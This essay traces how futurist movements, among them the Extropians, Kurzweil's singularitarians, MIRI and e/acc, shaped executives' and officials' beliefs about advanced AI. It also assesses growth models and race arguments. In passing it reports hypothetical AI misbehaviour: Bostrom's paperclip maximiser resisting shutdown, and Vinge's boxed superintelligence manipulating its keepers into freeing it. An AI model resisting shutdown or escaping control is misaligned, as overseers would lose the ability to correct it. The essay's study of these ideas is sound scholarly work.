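# How futurist movements shaped elite and policymaker beliefs about advanced AI

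## The movements and their beliefs about advanced AI

Since the 1980s, several overlapping movements have held that technology, especially artificial intelligence, will transform human life within a few generations. Some of their members expected machines smarter than people to end disease, ageing and scarcity. Others came to expect that such machines would kill everyone. Both groups took their case to executives, investors and officials. In June 2023, the Secretary-General of the United Nations repeated a warning about human extinction that a small circle of futurists had been giving for about twenty years. It is unclear whether the futurists' efforts led to his statement, since by then people in power had many other reasons to think about AI.

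Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, has no settled definition. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, use the term for AI that can match or surpass people across a range of tasks, and most of the people in this history mean roughly the same. Burden, Clarke and Whittlestone (2023), in *From Turing’s Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, quote the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition of superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". They call an AI system aligned if it behaves according to the values of a person, an institution or humanity as a whole. Alignment risk is the danger that an advanced system pursues aims its makers did not intend and cannot correct. The system need not be malicious. In Bostrom's best-known example, a superintelligent machine told to make as many paperclips as possible turns the Earth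 and everyone on it into a paperclip factory, and it resists being switched off because that would stop it from making more.

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's prospects, though *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that some writers use the term only for extinction and others use it for any large risk to the species.

"Singularity" is the loosest of these terms. It generally means a point at which machine intelligence passes human intelligence and change becomes too fast or strange to foresee. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an independent AI theorist, sorts believers into three schools. The Accelerating Change school holds that technology improves along a smooth exponential curve, so people can forecast it. The Event Horizon school holds that forecasting fails once minds greater than ours exist. The Intelligence Explosion school holds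 that an AI improves its own design, and each improvement makes the next one easier. People often hold all three views at once, even though the first two conflict over whether the future can be forecast.

### From the Extropians to Humanity+

The biologist Julian Huxley named transhumanism in 1957, using the word for the idea that humanity can transcend itself. Farman (2022), in *Transhumanism*, points out that Huxley's essay calls for "techniques of spiritual development" and leaves out the space travel and reproductive technology he speculated about elsewhere. A more technological version developed among American enthusiasts. Robert Ettinger proposed in the 1960s to freeze the dead until medicine could revive them, a practice called cryonics, and the futurist FM-2030 (born Fereidoun Esfandiary) taught courses on the coming "transhuman". According to Bostrom (2005), in *A history of transhumanist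 thought*, the clubs for life extension, cryonics and space colonisation that formed in the 1970s and 1980s often worked in isolation and shared no worldview.

Max More, a British philosopher who had moved to California, and Tom Bell, who wrote as Tom Morrow, published the first issue of the magazine *Extropy* in 1988 and founded the Extropy Institute in 1992. They used "extropy" to mean the opposite of entropy, the tendency of things to run down. More wrote the first definition of transhumanism in its modern sense and five principles to go with it: boundless expansion, self-transformation, dynamic optimism, intelligent technology and spontaneous order. Spontaneous order is the free-market idea that good order arises from individuals' choices without anyone planning it. Extropians looked forward to immense computing power, indefinite lifespans and the transfer of human minds to computers,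 and some argued that AI would improve itself explosively. They wanted freedom to pursue these goals and feared that regulation would get in the way. More later replaced "spontaneous order" with "open society", which softened the libertarian tone.

The institute's email list probably mattered more than its magazine. Bostrom recalls that many people in the mid-1990s first encountered transhumanist views there, and that the quality of the postings varied, "putting it mildly". *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list*, a page introducing a searchable archive, reproduces a list of notable members that includes Bostrom, Yudkowsky, Kurzweil, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, the economist Robin Hanson, the nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler and Julian Assange.

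Bostrom and another philosopher, David Pearce, founded the World Transhumanist Association in early 1998. They wanted it to include transhumanists of all political views, be taken seriously by universities, and avoid the "cultishness" that critics saw in earlier gatherings. The association existed alongside the Extropy Institute for eight years, until the institute's board closed it in 2006, although Farman describes the association as following the institute's dissolution. By 2005 the association had about 3,000 members in more than 100 countries. It aimed to make enhancement technologies safely available to everyone. Its members did not share a forecast for AI. Bostrom wrote that some thought a singularity likely, while others thought that progress in AI would probably never bring any very sudden change. Institut Diderot's *L’avenir du transhumanisme* (2020) records that the association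 took the name Humanity+ in 2008.

### The singularity believers

The argument that came to dominate the subject is older than any of these organisations. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual activity could design still better machines. An "intelligence explosion" would follow, and the first such machine would be the last invention humanity need make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Burden and colleagues include this proviso when they quote Good, but Bostrom's 2005 history omits it, although Bostrom later wrote the most widely read book about what happens if the proviso fails.

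Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and science fiction writer, turned the idea into a prediction. Fisher and Severini credit him with the first published claim, in 1983, that a technological singularity is inevitable. Ten years later, in a paper for NASA, he predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years and that the human era would end shortly after. He based this on accelerating technology, an intelligence explosion, and competition. He relied heavily on competition, arguing that whoever built such a machine first would gain so much advantage that nobody would hold back. Vinge thought the result might be the physical extinction of humanity, but his argument left governments little to do, because any that abstained would only lose the race.

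Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who later worked at Google, started from similar premises but was much more optimistic. He projected from what he called the law of accelerating returns that human and machine intelligence would merge in 2045, and he described this as humanity's destiny. Such ideas had little standing at the time. In *Our Final Century*, the astronomer Martin Rees, himself no optimist about technology, put Vinge and Kurzweil "at the very edge (or even beyond) the visionary fringe".

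In 2008 Kurzweil and the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis founded Singularity University in California, and Diamandis later started Abundance360, a membership programme for executives. These exponential-technology institutions taught Kurzweil's optimistic view that AI, like computing power before it, would keep doubling in capability at a steady rate. They asked leaders to plan for this growth and build on it, which was much easier to ask of a chief executive than signing up for cryonics.

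### How one circle became two camps

Yudkowsky was twenty when he and two backers, Brian and Sabine Atkins, founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in July 2000. The organisation, now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), set out to build smarter-than-human AI but has spent most of its existence warning against it. MIRI's website gives the founding goal as "accelerating progress towards smarter-than-human AI". The institute's chief executive, Malo (2024), explains in *MIRI 2024 mission and strategy update* that the founders assumed greater intelligence would bring greater morality, so the sooner such AI was built, the better.

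According to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, the institute's tax form gave its purpose as creating a "Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". Within a year, Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, asked whether an artificial mind would act benevolently or malevolently and proposed a design for a benevolent one. The founders were therefore aware of the problem almost from the start, but they did not yet regard it as a reason to stop trying to build one.

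That came in late 2002, according to Yudkowsky's 2008 essay *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*. He looked back at the AI proposals he had written in 1997 and saw what they would have done if anyone had carried them out. Even after he accepted that friendliness mattered, he wrote, he had not believed emotionally that the project could fail, and he kept building careful arguments for continuing at full speed. He now resolved to go no further until he knew it was safe. Malo dates the institute's change of direction to around 2003. Burden and colleagues consider the exact date unclear, and the wording on the tax form stayed the same until 2007. The evidence for the earlier date is mostly Yudkowsky's memory, though he has also disowned everything he wrote in 2002 or before, which is consistent with that date.

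The two camps kept meeting for years after their opinions diverged. Kurzweil, Yudkowsky and the investor Peter Thiel started the Singularity Summit at Stanford in 2006, with More, Bostrom and Drexler among the speakers. It became the annual conference of Yudkowsky's institute and helped the AI company DeepMind get funding. Kurzweil and Yudkowsky were both still on the programme in 2011.

Meanwhile, people worried about advanced AI built their own institutions. Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005 to study threats to humanity's survival, including AI, and his book *Superintelligence* (2014) won praise from Bill Gates and Elon Musk. From about 2006 to 2012, Yudkowsky's institute put most of its effort into building communities, including the rationalists, who gathered online to study how to reason better. Effective altruism, a movement that seeks to do the most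 good with a given amount of money or work, later brought funds and staff. *Extropia's Children Redux* (Evans, 2023) traces rationalism, effective altruism and the whole debate on AI risk back to the Extropian list. This is plainly right for rationalism, but effective altruism also grew out of Giving What We Can, which the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill launched in 2009 to direct donations to the world's poor.

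These safety-focused communities now include many researchers who never read the Extropians' emails. *Whose Safety?* (2026) adopts the term "epistemic community" for them, meaning people in alignment, evaluation, governance and related fields who share methods, funders and a concern with catastrophe. Some critics treat the whole field as transhumanism under a new name. The community's members agree that advanced AI could escape human control but disagree about the remedy. Many work on technical safeguards or on rules for AI companies, while MIRI wants an international agreement to halt progress toward smarter-than-human AI.

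Even MIRI has not given up the older hope of building superintelligence. Malo writes that its leaders would think it an "enormous tragedy" if humanity never did. Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares still favour a transhumanist programme, but they want people to enhance human intelligence first, perhaps by uploading minds to computers, and leave alignment to the smarter humans who result.

In January 2026 More, Yudkowsky and two other veterans of the list, Anders Sandberg and Natasha Vita-More, met online to argue about AI again. Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026), by a reviewer who describes himself as firmly pro-AI, reports that they now disagree widely. "We've known each other for decades," Vita-More told the others. "We're not aligned." More stressed the harm of doing without AGI, since everyone alive is dying of age and AGI might help. Yudkowsky proposed a treaty under which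 the United States and China would stand ready to bomb data centres in countries that broke it.

Fisher and Severini would put all four in one camp, the "transformationalists", who expect AGI to remake society, for good or ill. They contrast this camp with sceptics, who doubt that AI will live up to that expectation. An official who hears from Kurzweil's followers and then from Yudkowsky's may think she has heard both sides, although the two groups draw different conclusions from the same main premise, that AGI will remake society.

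### The accelerationists

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, was the last of these movements to appear, and it formed in reaction to those worried about AI. It began online in 2022 and grew out of accelerationism, a philosophical position that *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) summarises as the belief that the only way out of the problems of capitalism and technology is through them. Its main founder was the physicist Guillaume Verdon, writing under the pseudonym Beff Jezos, and the movement's name is a jab at effective altruism. Its followers hold that everything good comes from growth, that free markets organise a technological society best, and that intelligence and energy use should feed each other without limit. They want AI developed fast and without restraint. The paper is critical of the movement, complaining of "blind faith in markets", but its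 summary is one that followers could accept. These beliefs recognisably include More's idea of spontaneous order from thirty years earlier.

Accelerationists also have a theory of their own influence. *Existential Conversations with Large Language Models* (2024) quotes the philosopher Nick Land on "hyperstition", a feedback loop in which a cultural belief helps make itself true. Land thought capitalist economies were especially prone to it because confidence influences investment. A forecast of AGI works this way when it draws investment into AGI.

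### A movement without one politics

Transhumanist ideas do not push policy in a single direction. Taillandier (2021), in *“Staring into the Singularity” and Other Posthuman Tales*, studied mainly American sources from the 1960s onward and found three pictures of the posthuman future, each based on a different strand of liberal thought. In the Promethean picture, individuals remake themselves and should have unlimited liberty to do so. In the spontaneous picture, the market orders knowledge that no planner could gather. In the scalar picture, the aim is to serve the sum of everyone's interests over the very long run.

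More's principles combine the first two pictures, self-transformation and spontaneous order. Bostrom's later work on existential risk belongs with the scalar one, as does much of effective altruism. The pictures imply quite different government policies. A Promethean would want the government to leave people's bodies alone, while a believer in spontaneous order would want it to leave markets alone. Someone who weighs all future lives against the profits of the next few years may conclude that it should shut an industry down. Taillandier's companion essay, *From Boundless Expansion to Existential Threat*, makes a similar division into libertarian, liberal and conservative positions, where the conservative position is about preserving intelligence and civilisation from catastrophe.

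Other scholars find the same variety. *Up/Down Politics and Techno-Human Relations* calls transhumanism a "schismatic discourse" in which Bostrom and Kurzweil contradict More's core tenets. Farman contrasts James Hughes, the sociologist who ran the World Transhumanist Association as its secretary and argued for a socially progressive version, with a dominant Silicon Valley strain hostile to government. Jeffrey (2025), in *Implications of Transhumanist Future Visions on Present-Day Social and Technological Innovation*, argues from interviews that the movement's flexibility lets very different people mobilise together but also makes it fragment. Knowing that a leader has absorbed "transhumanism" is therefore little help in predicting what that leader will do.

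### A test of influence

A movement can reach a powerful person without changing anything, so the evidence in later sections has to pass four steps:

1. The leader met the idea.
2. The leader adopted it.
3. The leader acted on it.
4. The leader would have acted differently without it.

Guest lists, course rolls and speeches are good evidence only for the first step. The speakers at the 2006 Singularity Summit included Bill McKibben, an environmentalist who had written a book against human enhancement, so speaking there did not imply agreement. Those who did agree may have come because they already held those views. Speeches are also weak evidence of belief because politicians borrow words from their staff, their hosts and the news. When Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, opened a forum on AI in 2023, he asked those present for their "p(doom)", the safety communities' slang for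 the probability that AI leads to catastrophe. Malo, who was in the room, found this heartening. The question shows that the term had reached Schumer, but not what probability he would give himself.

Showing that a leader adopted a movement's idea requires evidence of the leader's own reasoning, such as the same claim made in several settings, private letters or testimony, or a willingness to state it despite personal or political risk. The leader must also have come to the belief after contact with the movement, or the contact cannot have been its source. Showing that the leader acted on the idea requires a specific decision, such as a clause in a law, an appointment, a budget or an investment, and the decision's content should fit that idea rather than just a general enthusiasm for technology.

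The fourth step, showing counterfactual influence, is the hardest. It requires comparing a policy with its earlier drafts, or comparing leaders with similar ones who never encountered the idea, and seriously examining rival causes. The largest rival cause is the technology itself. Malo credits developments like the release of ChatGPT with widening what policymakers would discuss, and an official who began to worry in 2023 may have been reacting to ChatGPT itself. Interviews help, and Jeffrey used them to ask how transhumanist visions enter investment decisions and whether they affect the work of engineers and scientists. But people reconstruct their motives afterwards, and an investor may credit a vision because it makes a better story than following other investors.

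António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, meets more of the test's conditions than most. In late May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, published a statement on the risk of extinction from AI. Less than two weeks later Guterres cited the experts' warning, said that the world must take it seriously, and proposed measures toward global governance of AI. But he had already announced plans for an advisory body on AI in his 2020 *Roadmap for Digital Cooperation*. The statement may have given him urgency and a better argument for something he already intended to do.

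The test can also miss people who have encountered the idea indirectly. Fisher and Severini observe that many experts dropped the mystical-sounding language of the singularity but kept its assumptions about where technology is heading. A minister could pick up those assumptions from a consultant's slides without ever appearing on a guest list.

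## The arguments that executives and officials were given

Futurists put four main arguments to people with money or authority, and each came with advice. If technology improves exponentially, executives should invest before the gains become obvious. If it will soon make the necessities of life cheap, officials should not obstruct it. If a machine can redesign itself, its builders should make sure it is safe before making it more intelligent. And if rivals will build advanced AI regardless, a company or country should build it first. The third argument called for delay, which conflicts with the urgency of the first and fourth.

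### Accelerating returns

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) argues that most forecasters mistakenly project the recent pace of change forward in a straight line, because a short stretch of an exponential curve looks straight. He holds that the pace doubles about every ten years. If so, a hundred years of progress at the 2001 rate would take only 25 years, and the twenty-first century would see about 20,000 years' worth. His main evidence is a chart of 49 calculators and computers, beginning with the machines that processed the 1890 American census. On the chart, the computing speed that $1,000 could buy doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by the time he wrote.

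The appendix to his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), derives such a curve from two assumptions. Let W be the world's knowledge of how to build computers, and V the computing power that a fixed sum of money buys. Kurzweil assumes that computing power is proportional to knowledge, and that knowledge grows at a rate proportional to computing power, since people use computers to design better computers:

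V = c₁W

dW/dt = c₂V

Putting the first equation into the second gives dW/dt = c₁c₂W. Knowledge then grows in proportion to itself, like a bank balance earning compound interest, and the solution is an exponential, W = W₀e^(c₁c₂t). Kurzweil next adds money. If the resources spent on computing, N, also grow exponentially, as N = c₃e^(c₄t), and knowledge grows in proportion to N times V, then

dW/dt = c₁c₂c₃e^(c₄t)W

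Now the growth rate itself grows exponentially. Kurzweil calls the result double exponential growth, and it matches the shortening doubling times on his chart.

Kurzweil's model produces exponential growth because it assumes that knowledge grows at a rate proportional to existing knowledge, W. A more general model would make the rate proportional to Wᵃ, where the exponent a measures how much existing knowledge helps people find more. Kurzweil's case is a = 1. If a is greater than 1, knowledge becomes infinite at a finite date, a result he considers and rejects because matter and energy appear to be finite. He does not consider values below 1, since he thinks proportionality is already "clearly conservative" because innovations tend to multiply one another's effects. Yet if a is one half, knowledge grows only as the square of time, and its yearly percentage growth shrinks towards zero. Exponentially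 growing resources would restore exponential growth in that case, but only the ordinary kind, and only for as long as somebody keeps raising the budget.

There is some evidence that a is below 1. Fisher and Severini cite the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who estimated in 2020 that research productivity halves about every 13 years, with declines in farming and cancer research as well as computer chips. That estimate predates AI systems that do research themselves, so it may not hold for the coming decade, but it does weaken Kurzweil's claim that he chose the cautious assumption. His chart cannot show whether a is below 1 because it records only V, and nobody has separately measured "world knowledge", which has no unit.

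Kurzweil's forecast depended far more on rapid growth in computing power per dollar than on his estimate of the brain's capacity. He put that capacity at 20 million billion calculations per second and expected $1,000 to buy that much computing around 2023. He calculated that if the brain turned out to be a thousand times more complex, the date would slip by about nine years, and if it were a billion times more complex, by about 24.

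The argument for executives was partly about timing. In Edge's *The Singularity*, Kurzweil says he first studied technology trends as an entrepreneur, so that he "could catch the wave at the right time". According to Geraci (2010), in *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI*, Peter Diamandis made a similar pitch to Singularity University's clients, promising chief executives "the forward looking radar they need" to see how technology might transform their industries over five to ten years.

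In January 2001, Kurzweil also argued that the US Federal Reserve's economic models were "fundamentally flawed" because they assumed linear growth, and that its high interest rates were destroying trillions of dollars of wealth. He thought official forecasts for state pensions made the same mistake. He said share prices "should triple" if investors understood exponential growth. He expected investors to accept this over the next several years, giving the market a strong and continuing lift, but American shares fell for most of the next two years.

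Even an investor who is right about the doubling has to work out who will profit from it. The rapid improvement that makes a field attractive to enter early also destroys much of what early investors pay for. Kurzweil's speech-recognition company could charge only about a quarter of its current software's price for the previous version, and could not give away the one before that. At least one competitor that fell behind went out of business.

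### Thirty doublings

Teachers of exponential technology often ask their audience to imagine walking thirty steps of one metre, which cover 30 metres. One metre doubled thirty times is about 1.07 billion metres, or nearly 27 times around the Earth. Kurzweil prefers the story of the emperor who agrees to pay the inventor of chess in rice, with one grain on the first square and twice as many on each square after it. The emperor owes about 4 billion grains, one large field's worth, halfway across the board, and 18 million trillion by the end. Kurzweil counted slightly more than 32 doublings in computer performance since the Second World War, which put the world of 2001 at the start of the second half of the board.

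The arithmetic is correct, and it breaks people's habit of assuming that growth is linear. But the doubling can continue across the chessboard only because the story gives the board 64 squares and has the emperor promise rice without limit. Most things that grow in the real world slow down as they approach a ceiling, following an S-shaped curve. The table compares an exponential that starts at 1 with a logistic curve, the standard S-curve, which also starts at 1 and grows almost identically at first but levels off at 1,000.

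| Doubling periods | Exponential | S-curve with a ceiling of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 32 | 31 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 506 |
| 15 | 32,768 | 970 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 999 |

After five periods the two curves differ by 3 per cent, less than the error in most measurements of technology, so nobody could tell from the early data which curve they were on. They could not estimate the ceiling either, because a ceiling of a million would give nearly the same first five readings. The S-curve makes its largest absolute gains around the tenth period, just as it begins to bend, so an executive who judged by the size of the latest gain would be most impressed just when growth was about to slow.

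Kurzweil accepted that any single technology follows an S-curve, just as rabbits in a new country multiply until they run out of food. He expected the shrinking of transistors on flat chips to end by 2019. But he argued that when one technology reaches its limit, another takes over. Computing had already passed from electromechanical calculators to relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits, and he expected three-dimensional chips next. In his view, these S-curves together form one continuing exponential. He thought the ultimate limits of matter and energy would not stop the growth during this century.

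The tops of successive S-curves lie on an exponential if each new technology raises the ceiling tenfold and the technologies arrive at regular intervals. If each raises the ceiling by the same amount instead, the tops lie on a straight line. If each takes twice as long to arrive as the one before, growth eventually falls behind any exponential, even with tenfold jumps. Four successful transitions from one technology to the next are decent evidence that a fifth will come, but weaker evidence that it will come on schedule.

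Theodore Modis, a forecaster whose research supplied much of the data in *The Singularity Is Near*, thinks Kurzweil is looking at the middle of one large S-curve, because everything that grows under competition meets a limit. According to Fisher and Severini, Kurzweil answers that they disagree only about how long the levelling off will take. Modis has himself had trouble estimating a limit from a curve. In 2005 he fitted an S-curve to the spread of the internet. He was right that the percentage of people using it must have a ceiling, but he expected it to settle at around 72 per cent, and Fisher and Severini put the American figure at about 92 per cent and rising.

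### Abundance

The abundance argument holds that the price of everything people need will fall the way the price of computing has. As more of medicine, manufacturing and energy comes to depend on information, the reasoning goes, more of it will get cheaper as fast as computing does. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has called this "Moore's Law for everything", after the regular doubling of transistors on a chip, and has described the resulting future as both "unimaginably great" and "unstoppable".

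The advice to officials rests on a moral argument. If technology will cure diseases, people die while they wait for it, and whoever causes the delay shares the blame. Kurzweil asks whether anyone should tell millions of cancer patients that their treatments have been cancelled because somebody might one day misuse the same methods. The investor Marc Andreessen makes a similar argument in his "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" of 2023. The argument's optimism about technology still reaches business readers. In *The death of humanity*, an opinion piece for *Fortune*, Messer (2026) assures them that humanity is not about to die, that people who say it is are selling something, and that "the most magical age in human history" is arriving.

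One of Kurzweil's own examples shows how his economic argument can fail. He reported that the oil company BP Amoco had cut its cost of finding oil from nearly $10 a barrel in 1991 to less than $1, and he offered this as a sign of massive deflation. Yet in 2008 oil sold for more than $100 a barrel. Better software had made oil cheap to find, but its price also depended on drilling, demand and the governments that owned it. Cheap intelligence could similarly make every design and diagnosis nearly free while leaving land, minerals and hospital beds as scarce as before.

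The advice not to obstruct also goes further than Kurzweil did. He opposed giving up whole fields of technology, which he wrote would be "economic suicide" and would drive the work underground to people with fewer scruples. But he supported what he called fine-grained relinquishment, such as an agreement not to build machines that can copy themselves in the natural environment. He also wanted regulators to oversee the rest, so an official could accept his whole forecast and still write rules.

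In *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, Belsunces Gonçalves (2025) is more critical of such promises. He defines "deep hype" as promises about the transformation of civilisation that lie so far in the future that hardly anyone can check them now. It can therefore sustain attention and investment for much longer than ordinary hype, which collapses when a product disappoints. He argues that regulation begins to look obsolete because the promised future seems both vast and certain. His paper is theoretical and relies on statements by AGI's promoters, which are good evidence of how they sell it but not of why investors bought. Some investors may have bought shares only because they expected to resell them to more enthusiastic buyers.

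### The intelligence explosion

I. J. Good's argument requires only a first machine clever enough to start a chain of better ones, not a smooth curve. Good thought it "more probable than not" that somebody would build that first machine within the twentieth century. His 1965 paper, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, opens by claiming that humanity's survival depends on building one early. Later readers used the same reasoning to reach nearly the opposite conclusion.

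Futurists argued from how fast AI might improve itself. Developers normally make aircraft and medicines safer by studying failures. If an AI went from matching human researchers to far surpassing them within weeks, its makers might have no chance to study the first serious failure, so they would have to work out how to control it beforehand. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* is the best-known statement of this argument. An official who accepts it should fund safety research now and be ready to hold back more capable systems until that research succeeds. The advice would be the same whether such rapid improvement were five years away or fifty.

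Good showed that a machine might improve its successor, but did not show that the improvements would keep growing. Yudkowsky reframed this as a question about the returns on "cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much further a mind improves when it uses its gains in intelligence to improve itself. For example, suppose the first improvement is worth one unit, and each improvement makes possible another that is k times as large. The total is 1 + k + k² + k³ and so on, which approaches 2 if k is 0.5 and 10 if k is 0.9, but grows without limit if k is 1 or more. Yudkowsky describes the real economics of this process as an open problem.

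Good's argument and Kurzweil's law thus depend on much the same unknown, how far present ability helps to produce more ability. Even if it helps less than expected, the case for safety can still hold. A process that stopped at ten times its starting point would not be an explosion in the mathematical sense, but it could still leave people facing machines they could not outwit.

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) argued that the natural alternative, locking the machine up, would fail. He asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. One day for the masters would give the prisoner more than 2,700 years to devise "helpful advice" that happened to lead to freedom. Vinge did not trust built-in rules either, because rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine less able than one without them. He expected competitors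 to prefer the more able machine, and this argument about competition causes the most trouble for anyone who wants to make AI safe first.

### The race

Vinge wrote, "If the technological Singularity can happen, it will." He argued that work would continue even if every government were in "deadly fear" of the result, and that a law against it would only give the economic, military and even artistic advantages to somebody else. Fisher and Severini count this "competition explosion" as a third force behind the singularity, alongside self-improving intelligence and ever-faster hardware.

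Vinge was less certain than that sentence suggests. He based his timing on the steady improvement of hardware, and said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. But he also described how it might never arrive. At a workshop in 1992, most participants expected computers to match the brain's raw power in ten to forty years, but a minority suspected single neurons do far more computing than people assumed. If they were right, the computers of the day might have fallen short by a factor of ten billion, and hardware might level off in the early 2000s because engineers could not automate the design work. Later, in *Talk for USENIX'05* (Vinge, 2005), he presented the singularity as one of several scenarios, and as "a little extreme".

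Vinge thought people could not prevent the singularity but could still influence how it began. He did not tell governments to race. He wanted more work on what he called intelligence amplification, in which people become more capable by working closely with computers. His suggestions included chess tournaments for teams of humans and machines, and software that would let a group work better than its best member. A minister could easily miss all this and conclude only that somebody will build the technology, so their own country should do it first.

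That lesson holds only if the winner can control what it builds. If two governments each believe the first to reach superintelligence will gain a lasting advantage, each does better by racing, whatever the other does. But if both believe that no builder could control the machine, winning is worth nothing to them, and each has a reason to keep an agreement to stop, provided it can check that the other is complying. Vinge expected the race to continue regardless, in effect assuming that governments would never be frightened enough to see winning as worthless, or would never trust one another enough to stop.

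There is some testimony that American officials reasoned this way. Shortly before stepping down as President Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan warned of a "catastrophic" outcome if China rather than America controlled AI's "potentially god-like powers". Drawing on off-the-record conversations, Farrell (2025) reports in *The Same Old Fantasies Behind AI and New Technology* that prominent people in the administration thought something like Vinge's singularity was close, in which case a lead of a couple of years would be decisive. Farrell calls this the main reason the United States denied China the most advanced chips for training AI.

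If Farrell is right, these officials had heard the idea, adopted it and acted on it. But nobody else can examine the conversations, and Farrell is a firm critic of both the policy and the belief. His account also does not show that the officials would have acted differently without the idea. The United States had ordinary military reasons to keep advanced chips from a rival, and it might have restricted them even if nobody had expected a singularity.

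Fisher and Severini worry more about how the belief that AGI is inevitable affects the people who hold it. They argue that if AGI does become inevitable, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors came to think it was. Each company then points to the others' spending as proof that stopping is impossible.

### Assumptions about history

Optimists and worriers both expect AGI to remake society, and that expectation rests on non-technical assumptions. Fisher and Severini find three questions behind it that no expert can settle from knowledge of today's AI. The first is whether intelligence is possible without biology and whether people would recognise it. The second is how far ahead anyone can forecast technology, and the third is whether innovation will keep overcoming obstacles.

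Optimists and worriers broadly agree that machines can be intelligent and that progress will continue or speed up, and both are willing to forecast decades ahead. Temperament may matter as much as evidence in whether they expect the result to be good. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel prize-winning AI researcher who left Google to warn about the technology, has partly attributed his fears to being "mildly depressed".

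Assumptions about history can also enter forecasts through more respectable sources. Bostrom rejected Vinge's and Kurzweil's extrapolations and relied on surveys of AI experts instead. Fisher and Severini suspect that many of those experts got their expectations from the same singularity literature. In one of the surveys, 31 per cent of the people approached replied, and about 68 per cent of respondents came from conferences that the pollsters had organised. A minister who read that experts expected human-level AI by mid-century would have had no way of knowing this.

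Events since Fisher and Severini wrote in January 2025 have weakened part of the sceptical case they present. They cite the economist Daron Acemoglu's argument that AI trained on human behaviour will mostly reproduce it and not do better than people, but AI systems have since proved theorems that had defeated mathematicians. Their point about forecasting has held up better, because a machine's ability to prove a theorem in 2026 does not show how quickly hospitals or armies will change by 2040.

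Geraci, a scholar of religion, traces the shared view of history to ancient Jewish and Christian apocalyptic writing, in which God will soon defeat the evil that makes good people suffer, and the faithful will live forever in a purified world, in new and glorious bodies. He finds the same pattern in the popular books of Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec. In their account, bodies limit and eventually kill us, but evolution will soon overcome them. Minds will then move into machines, where they will live without limit and even bring back the dead as simulations. Geraci calls this "Apocalyptic AI" and argues that its religious form gives it cultural authority, even among readers who think of themselves as secular. He points to Japan as evidence that other stories are possible, because Buddhist and Shinto traditions there let people welcome robots without expecting them to end history.

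Kurzweil calls the singularity "the goal of our civilization" and describes freeing the mind from the body as a spiritual quest. He also insists that such language describes where technology is going and is "not the basis for these predictions". He bases them on economics, arguing that companies make machines slightly more intelligent because customers pay for it. A prediction can resemble a religious one and still be true, so Geraci's comparison is more useful for explaining how the predictions were presented than for judging whether they are true. Even if Kurzweil's equations are correct, they give only a rate of growth in computing and don't show whether the outcome is good, yet audiences heard about the growth and the promise of salvation together.

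### What slows everything else down

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2015), the economist William Nordhaus proposed an economic test for a singularity, based on how easily computing can replace other inputs, especially labour. If it can replace them easily, businesses will use computing for more of their work as it gets cheaper, and growth will accelerate. If computing mainly works alongside people and buildings, the inputs that do not get cheaper will hold growth back.

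These two possibilities should affect economic statistics differently. If a singularity is approaching, productivity should grow faster each decade, more of national income should go to the owners of capital, and computers and software should make up a rising share of that capital. Nordhaus found that most of his tests came out negative and that the few positive trends were too slow to bring a singularity near. His data came from before the current AI boom, so his finding is out of date, but the tests are still usable. They are less useful to someone worried about alignment risk, because an AI could escape control inside a single laboratory long before national statistics showed any change.

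In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor rejected the view of AI as a separate, potentially superintelligent species, which they found in both utopian and dystopian accounts. They compared AI with electricity and the internet, which transformed society but were still "normal" technologies.

By November 2026 they had changed the emphasis. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call advanced AI transformative and list the prospect of AI improving itself among the things that need evidence. They chart views of AI by how seriously people take its potential and the bottlenecks between a new capability and its effects on society. Many chief executives of AI companies, they write, rate the potential high and ignore the bottlenecks, for instance by predicting a century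 of progress within a few years. Kapoor and colleagues take both seriously. They expect the speed of human and organisational change to set the pace, and they want governments to reform institutions and make society more resilient. In their view, alignment is only one part of the defence against AI's risks.

Business readers heard about this within two weeks. *The neglected quadrant in AI strategy* (Neely, 2026), a consultant's summary for executives, illustrates it with medicine. If a new drug takes four years to discover and six to test in clinical trials, using AI to cut discovery to a week would still leave six years of trials. Neely advises executives to redesign the slow part, which for most companies means approval chains and procurement rules. Most singularity literature doesn't offer executives advice they can act on so quickly.

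But the argument from bottlenecks weakens forecasts of rapid abundance more than warnings about loss of control, because bottlenecks slow down those who respect them. A drug company has to wait for its trials, but an AI system that had escaped its makers' control would not wait for approval, and neither would a government using AI to attack another.

### The 2029 and 2045 forecasts

Kurzweil gave dates, so his predictions are easier to check than those of most other promoters of deep hype. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), which is critical of him, records the two best-known predictions. He expects machines to manage "everything that any human being can do" by 2029, and people to have multiplied their intelligence a billionfold by 2045 by merging with machines.

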